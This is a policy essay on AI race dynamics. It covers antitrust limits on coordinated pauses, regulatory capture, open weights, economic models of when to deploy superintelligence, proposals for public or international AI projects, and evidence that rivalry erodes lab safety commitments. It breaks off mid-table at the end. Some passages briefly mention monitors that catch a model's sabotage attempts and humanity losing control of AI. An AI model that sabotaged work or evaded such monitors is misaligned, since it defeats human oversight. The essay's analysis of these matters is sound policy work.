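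The features that would make a private pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Rivals need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, proof of compliance and penalties for cheating, and each of these is evidence of an agreement. OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it has the same problem. Felstead notes that OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing, but helping the project would probably require an agreement with a competitor.

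Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Judges might be more sympathetic to an agreement to pause if it was meant to prevent a catastrophe, but no company can be sure of that before signing one.

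The antitrust objection applies to a slowdown that the companies run themselves but not to one that Congress orders, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals.

### Research and standards

Competitors have more freedom to do research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to bodies that develop technical standards. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times their loss, but participants that notify the government can limit what they might owe to the loss itself. If a court found that a joint project had reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month for a year, the subscribers' loss would be $1.2 billion. Companies that had given notice would owe that amount instead of $3.6 billion.

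The act would probably not protect a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect shared secrets. But much of the safety work that developers want to do together needs no such restriction. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to cause serious trouble, as long as the companies don't discuss prices or release dates.

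A safety standard can also leave companies free to compete. Suppose developers agree not to sell a model until a monitoring system catches 99% of its attempts at sabotage in a set test. A company that meets the standard in two weeks can start selling then, at any price it likes, so its rivals have a reason to solve the problem faster. Suppose instead they agree that nobody will release a model before June. A company that finishes its safety work in March gains nothing by finishing early. The June agreement limits output, while the testing standard rewards safety and is much easier to defend in court.

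Agreeing only on a test is a good answer to the claim that all cooperation on safety amounts to a cartel, but developers can still race to pass the test and to build the next model. They could also abuse the standard by choosing a test that only their own models can pass.

### An exemption, or something else

Amodei asked for a waiver that covered conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. A "moat" is a barrier that protects a business from competitors.

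*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions.

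A lab that will slow down only if its rivals do can consistently ask for both a law and a contract, since either could give it what it wants. But a lab that only wanted less competition might make the same requests, so they are weak evidence of a lab's motives.

Antitrust specialists mostly prefer a smaller step than a formal exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of unnamed experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but their view doesn't especially suit the AI companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also wants clearer guidance on joint safety testing. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination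 Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already allows more such work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

The Justice Department can give a company a "business review letter" stating whether it expects to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure the company about federal prosecutors, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could protect companies more fully without allowing a pause. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

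Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and instead propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has "real leadership". Supervision is one way to keep such talks from becoming a cartel. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends a supervised process for writing standards, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the power grid. Industry experts help write the rules at both, but a federal agency must approve them.

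The history of the power grid suggests that talks alone may not be enough. NERC's standards were still voluntary when a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress then made them compulsory by law.

### Rules that protect the companies already ahead

A law would solve the antitrust problem, but the companies might shape it to suit themselves. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. US airlines are a well-known example. From 1938 to 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it let no new company join the major carriers.

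People who agree on little else make this objection to the AI companies' proposals. They include Karpf and the writer Cory Doctorow, critics of big technology companies who want the government to do more, and the venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and David Sacks, who want it to do less.

Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objects that Amodei wants the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which would give the company an advantage. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and predicts that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there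 and may not want to offend the company first. Karpf considers Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, a closer comparison.

Doctorow has argued for years that regulatory capture results from concentration. A hundred competing companies seldom agree on what to ask of a government, whereas five can agree and have large profits to spend on lobbying. His remedy is to break up dominant companies so that governments can regulate them properly.

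Horowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In December 2023, he announced that his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would start funding political candidates, and he accused the largest technology companies of seeking regulatory capture to preserve their monopolies. He wants lighter rules so that start-ups can compete. His firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, including the French developer Mistral, and would profit from their success.

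Sacks, who advises President Trump, says the companies can slow down whenever they like, and asks why they would need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He thinks product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline the industry (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His challenge is fair to any executive who blames the law for a decision the company could make alone. But a lab that slows down alone bears the whole cost to its business and, in Gan's model, removes much less of the danger than a common rule would.

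The economic argument for capture is that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If a safety law cost every developer $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and reports, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual sales. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did, but a challenger that outgrows the exemption then has to pay just as it starts to threaten the leaders.

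Still, a proposal can be right even if it benefits the company behind it. The chemical company DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer, when it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The limits protected the ozone layer anyway. Asking how a rule affects newcomers is more useful than asking why a company supports it.

By that test, parts of Amodei's November outline look better than critics suggest. Its waiting period would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so developers further behind could use the time to catch up. Capping every lab's research at the same share of its computing power would favor the leaders more, because the biggest lab would stay the biggest. Mandatory evaluators would also answer part of Karpf's objection if the government paid them and they could not take jobs at the labs they had inspected.

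Fear of capture is a reason to distrust a private agreement or a law that the companies draft. It is a much weaker reason to reject a slowdown designed by people with no stake in it, provided officials keep the companies from gradually taking over its enforcement.

### Whether caution pays

Another suspicion is that the companies began calling for caution only when racing became too expensive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, observes that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

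The companies' accounts give some support to this view. Anthropic's spending on future models in the first half of 2026 came to about 60% of its revenue. If it had halved that spending while its rivals maintained theirs, it would have saved nearly $5 billion but might have lost customers to better models. If all the labs had cut back together, those customers would have had no better models to switch to. The labs could have profited from the agreement even if it made nobody safer, which is the kind of gain antitrust law is meant to prevent.

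The fall in AI stocks after Amodei's proposal is weak evidence about the labs' motives. It suggests that investors did not expect a slowdown to be profitable, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, and a company that sells chips would lose orders in a slowdown even if the labs gained.

A law could require developers to spend on safety research whatever a slowdown saves them on building stronger models. A company that wanted a slowdown only to cut its costs would then lose interest. How companies responded to this requirement would be better evidence of their motives than the essays they publish.

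### Open models as a check on a few companies

Some critics worry most about who will control the technology. Training an advanced model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs little. A company with more users can also collect more data, build a better model and attract still more users. Some economists therefore warn that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject that conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, several developers can survive in the market, and an agreement among the leaders could weaken competition that would otherwise last.

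Some people who fear concentration favor regulation. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a small group of entrenched companies controls the technology on which most AI products depend, and that rules set in advance would restrain them better than antitrust suits.

Others put their hopes in open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and change it. A business with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer raises prices, closes down or bans that business. Independent researchers can study the model without asking permission. All of this reduces the power of the few companies that can afford to train the largest models. At a 2024 Department of Justice workshop with Stanford University, panellists discussed how open weights help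 competition among developers and the companies that build on their models.

*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks argued for open models on a podcast in July 2026. Critics say the developers of Chinese open models stole intellectual property from American companies. Sacks replied that labelling the models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. Two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which they could run on their own machines without sending data to China. Sacks accused Anthropic of not wanting the competition. Anthropic does gain when customers have fewer cheap alternatives, but that does not show whether the theft allegations are true.

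The main reply is that publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder to prevent. A developer that sells access to a model can watch for criminals, block them and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and users can remove many of the safeguards with a little more training. The benefits of openness may easily outweigh this risk for a model whose worst likely use is spam, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic is different, because a single user could do enormous harm.

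A developer could compromise by giving a powerful hacking model first to people who defend computer systems, then publishing it some months later, once they have repaired the flaws it finds. But someone would have to choose who gets early access, which restores some of the power that open release takes away.

Open release would also slow the race, as in Gan's model, but only if it were complete and immediate. Developers that publish weights often withhold their training data, their methods and the model they are building next. Partial openness could slow the race by making a lead less valuable, but it could also speed it up, because labs would have less time to profit from each model and so more reason to hurry with the next one.

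The case for openness is compatible with a slowdown. A government could restrict only the most dangerous models and let developers publish the rest. A blanket ban on open weights would concentrate power much more, whether Congress or the companies imposed it.

### People who cannot wait

The objection that delay leads to preventable deaths applies to any slowdown, whoever runs it. Marc Andreessen, Horowitz's business partner, wrote in 2023 that any deceleration of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. Supporters of pacing cannot easily dismiss the premise, since Amodei himself predicted in 2024 that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

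About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. Delay could also reduce economic output. If AI raised the world economy's annual growth rate by one percentage point, starting a year later would leave output about 1% lower in every year that followed, or more than $1 trillion annually at the economy's present size.

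But an AI catastrophe could kill more people than a delay would. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-year delay that caused 6 million deaths would be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. For a catastrophe that killed 80 million people, the delay would have to reduce the chance by more than 7.5 points. Whether a delay would save lives overall therefore depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much researchers would learn in the extra year.

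The estimate of 6 million also assumes that a slowdown postpones all of AI's medical benefits by a full year. A limit on training stronger models would leave existing ones in use, and hospitals and drug researchers are still learning what those can do. Patients would lose only the extra help that stronger models would have given them in the meantime, though someone with a disease that only a stronger model could help to cure might still die because of the delay.

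## The case for public or joint development

Anyone who says that the labs are going too fast, or that a slowdown would lead to too many deaths, has to say what the right speed is. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out what speed a planner would choose. Some people doubt that commercial rivals will ever choose that speed, and want a public or international project to build the most advanced AI instead.

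### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can use AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year. Each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. The planner decides how many years to run the AI, and if humanity survives, everyone keeps the living standard they have reached.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything therefore costs as much as 6% of consumption, less than the 10% that another year of AI adds, so the planner continues. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost of the risk then equals the gain from growth:

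u(c) / [u′(c) × c] = g/δ

Here u(c) is a person's wellbeing at consumption c, u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk.

How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

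| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 2, wellbeing today is 6 by Jones's figures and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth could raise it by only a sixth. That is too little to justify a large risk of losing everything. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never uses AI in any of the three cases. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

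Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, humanity takes the risk once, when it adopts AI. With γ at 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

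A planner can use these limits to decide whether to use AI at all, but not how fast to develop it. In Gan's lower-risk scenario, the 25% chance of catastrophe from racing is within the 29% limit, but a planner who could wait would prefer the roughly 4% chance under the common rule. The planner would also pay a lot for safety. Jones values a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, or two and a half years' consumption.

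### A slow start

Acemoglu and Lensman ask in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. It would harm every sector that uses the technology, and about half of those sectors could not switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes the danger look smaller. Under the formula, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40. The planner therefore begins with the sectors where a failure would do least harm and adds the others as the estimated danger falls. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

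A more capable technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. It does more damage when it fails, and most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

Companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so one of the most harmful uses might come first. A government could tax the technology's use in each sector according to the harm it risks, or ban it from the most dangerous sectors until people know more about the risks.

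The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. By the paper's formulas, no sector should adopt the slower-growing version for about the first 18 years, which is hard to apply to a technology that more than a billion people already use. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover the dangers mainly through use, early trials in a few low-risk sectors become more valuable.

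### The people who die waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a case for more haste. Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds and raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch gives people alive today longer lives on average as long as

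(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A planner who can wait should accept much less risk than that. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then removes about two percentage points of risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in an immediate launch anyway, so waiting loses about 2% of people who would otherwise have survived. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at only eight months in this case, and at 2.6 years if research halves the risk each year.

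The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, the same formula gives a delay of 11 years instead of eight months. The right answer for people alive today lies between those figures, since more of them will die each year as they age.

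Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. If they count, extinction is far worse than a very large number of ordinary deaths, because it also prevents all later lives. The planner then compares the danger from AI mainly with other threats to humanity's survival, which a safe superintelligence might remove. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these dangers and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

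The table applies Bostrom's formula to all three cases. The last column assumes, for illustration, that other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that a successful launch would remove them.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay for people alive today, Bostrom's death rate | Same, at the current death rate | Best delay for all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
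| 5% | 10% | None | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 24 years | 42 years |

Giving more weight to future people can either lower or raise the risk worth taking with AI. Jones considers an AI that brings unlimited consumption at once. With γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if the AI brings only wealth. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because the population then grows faster forever and more people enjoy the longer lives. This assumes that humanity must take the risk now or never. If it could wait for a safer system, future generations could have the longer lives with less danger.

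In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom had already responded to part of this by saying that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly to AGI and then, once researchers can study the real system, pausing briefly before deploying it.

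Even Bostrom's approach can favour going slower than the labs. In Gan's scenario, safety research cuts the risk by almost two-thirds a year. If the risk in Bostrom's formula fell that fast, the best delay would be more than three years for a starting risk of 75% and nine months for a starting risk of 5%, even with the death rate that most favours haste.

### Three proposals to replace the race

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which share its costs and have one vote each on its council. The member states of a "CERN for AI" would likewise own its models, and its council would decide how fast to develop them. In July 2024 Euractiv reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had endorsed a €100 billion version. Under that plan, private firms would continue to develop AI alongside a public competitor with much less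 money than Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing.

A stricter version would ban everyone outside the joint project from the most advanced work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project as one way to end an international halt, with the restrictions still in force for everyone outside it. Such a project could shift resources to safety without losing ground to a rival. CERN offers little guidance on enforcing such a ban, because no company has wanted to build a giant particle collider for profit.

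*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that physics laboratories and bomb projects are poor models because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. Forethought prefers a commercial precedent, Intelsat, an international organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members invested in Intelsat, shared its revenue and voted in proportion to their stakes. The system covered the whole world within five years.

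Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies this design to AI. A small group of democracies would own the project, with the United States holding 52% of the shares and votes. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project and would divide control of its chips and model weights among several countries. Non-member countries would share the benefits, so they would have less reason to steal the models or start a race of their own.

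The 52% is meant to persuade the United States to join, but it would also let the American government win any vote that needs only a simple majority. The other members would need a veto over the most important decisions, or enough of the hardware to block a decision by refusing to cooperate. Intelsat's history also suggests that a joint project's monopoly might not last. The Soviet Union set up a competing system in 1971, and in 1984 President Reagan approved private American competitors, although the United States was Intelsat's largest member.

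The third proposal is a national project, in which the federal government would own the models, perhaps with companies as contractors, and the president and security officials would decide the pace. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress could ban private development, much as in 1946 it made the government the only owner of the material for nuclear weapons and the plants that produced it. But if the government funded a national project and let the companies continue, it would add another competitor.

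*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, alongside domestic regulation and international bodies modelled on those for nuclear technology.

| Proposal | Who owns the models | Who decides the pace | What stops private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Member states jointly | A council of member states | Nothing, or a ban in the stricter version |
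| Intelsat for AI | Member states, by investment | Members, with votes by investment | A ban on frontier training in member states |
| National project | One government | Its president and security officials | Nationalisation or a legal monopoly, if the legislature agrees |

### Pressure without profit

Merging the labs would remove their reason to take business from each other, but the merged company would still have little reason to consider harm to outsiders. A public body is supposed to consider that harm too, but the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows why it might not.

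NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised frequent, cheap shuttle flights and was aiming for 24 a year. It flew nine in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. Challenger's launch that January had already slipped several times. On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and the engineers feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Hot gas had leaked past the rings on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C).

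Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers could not prove that the rings would fail. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to show that it was unsafe. A public AI project with an ambitious deadline could likewise put the burden of proof on people who raise uncertain warnings about a model. NASA's managers also badly underestimated the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000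 flights, while some engineers put it near 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Public ownership did not make NASA cautious. There was some profit motive, since Thiokol wanted to keep its contract and NASA was competing to launch commercial satellites. The role of the schedule is disputed. The commission blamed it in part, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had not knowingly traded safety for speed, but had come to see damaged rings as normal because earlier flights had survived them.

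### Rivalry, secrecy and power

A national project would face a foreign rival instead of a commercial one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of AI. They see little sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme might itself start the race. Good intentions would not necessarily prevent one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which the competitors with the strongest incentive to race are those who most fear a catastrophe and trust their rival's safeguards least.

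A race can continue after the rival has dropped out. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 they had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but they continued the work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost no one else did.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. A government that treated its models as weapons would probably keep out most of the independent researchers who now test commercial ones. The Soviet nuclear industry, which was also publicly owned, learned from a 1975 accident near Leningrad that one of its reactor designs had a dangerous flaw, but it did not properly warn the operators at Chernobyl, who had reactors of the same type.

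Concentrated power may be the most serious objection. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers the possibility that the first company, country or coalition to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world, though competitors might soon catch up. A president who controlled that project could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. An international body would spread this power more widely, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that the body could become powerful compared with any one member.

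A public body could also be too slow. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the benefits may never come. Competition makes this less likely because a rival would eventually go ahead, but a single international project would have no rival.

Governments also don't usually give extinction the weight a planner would. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) observes that political decisions widely neglect the risk, as if it were close to zero. Greater awareness might not solve the problem, because people who think the world may end soon have less reason to invest in its future.

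### The defenders' replies

Supporters of public development can point to agencies that stayed careful under pressure. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It required documented proof that a submarine's critical parts were sound, and it gave safety officials authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Despite competing with the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia held the programme up as an example to NASA.

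SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, is good evidence that a public body can maintain safety despite rivalry. It is weaker evidence that an AI project could do as well, because the Navy knew how to test a weld or a valve, while nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a very capable model will stay under human control.

Defenders can answer concerns about rivalry between states by pointing out that enemies have worked together on verification before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the example of 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions while still competing in nuclear weapons. A government project could share its methods for checking AI systems with other countries without sharing the systems themselves.

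Supporters of a public project can reply that private development concentrates power too. The public cannot remove Anthropic's founders, for example. Voters can replace a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, although those checks would be weaker if the project were secret. An Intelsat-style project would concentrate power less, because no single country would hold all the chips and weights. That would also make it the hardest to set up, since the United States, where the leading labs are, would have to give up some control over a technology in which it believes it is ahead.

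## Do developers cut safety when rivals press them?

Whether binding rules and public projects are worth their drawbacks depends partly on whether rivalry makes developers less careful. Many experts think it does. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who on average put the chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual. Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real". These opinions are a reason to look for evidence, but they do not show what a developer does when a rival overtakes it.

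### A race for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine.

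Each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

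The table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, calculated with the paper's formulas. The last column gives the share of participants' choices after the first round that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
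| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two careful ones, so the 64% figure is not evidence that a race makes anyone worse off. The 90% version is stronger evidence, because participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time even though two players who always did so could expect only about 7 units each, compared with 59 for two careful players.

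The rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback but raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. Real AI markets may not reward such a small lead as much.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people who like gambling would choose Unsafe more often, but neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe more often at 10%, but the researchers added the 10% version later and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

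The strongest pattern was imitation. Players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round, a difference that would turn a 50% chance into 70%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only after rounds in which both had chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not another. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

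Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition increased unsafe choices. Showing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without rivals. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI accident could hurt customers, rivals and strangers.

A person playing for £2 has no board or safety staff and no reputation to protect, but also no investors waiting for revenue. The game is therefore reasonable evidence that unsafe behaviour can spread by imitation, but poor evidence of how often companies behave this way. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, funded Han.

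### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a strategy that starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Developers have written something similar into their safety policies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous models. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause allowing adjustments.

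The check on overall risk may fail when several developers apply it separately. Once one dangerous model is available, each additional one may add little danger. If several developers relax their safeguards for that reason, the combined increase in risk could be large.

OpenAI gives competition as its reason for the clause, but it was not the first to write one. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote, so OpenAI may have been copying a rival's wording rather than responding to a rival's product. The clause requires OpenAI to announce publicly any use of it, and OpenAI has announced none. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the changes it had made by then were stricter. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the freedom to match a careless rival, but not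 that it has done so.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy several times before it dropped that promise. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the required security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that standard. Anthropic said the dangers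 in question did not depend much on insiders stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to follow the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on competitors and applies to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

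| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
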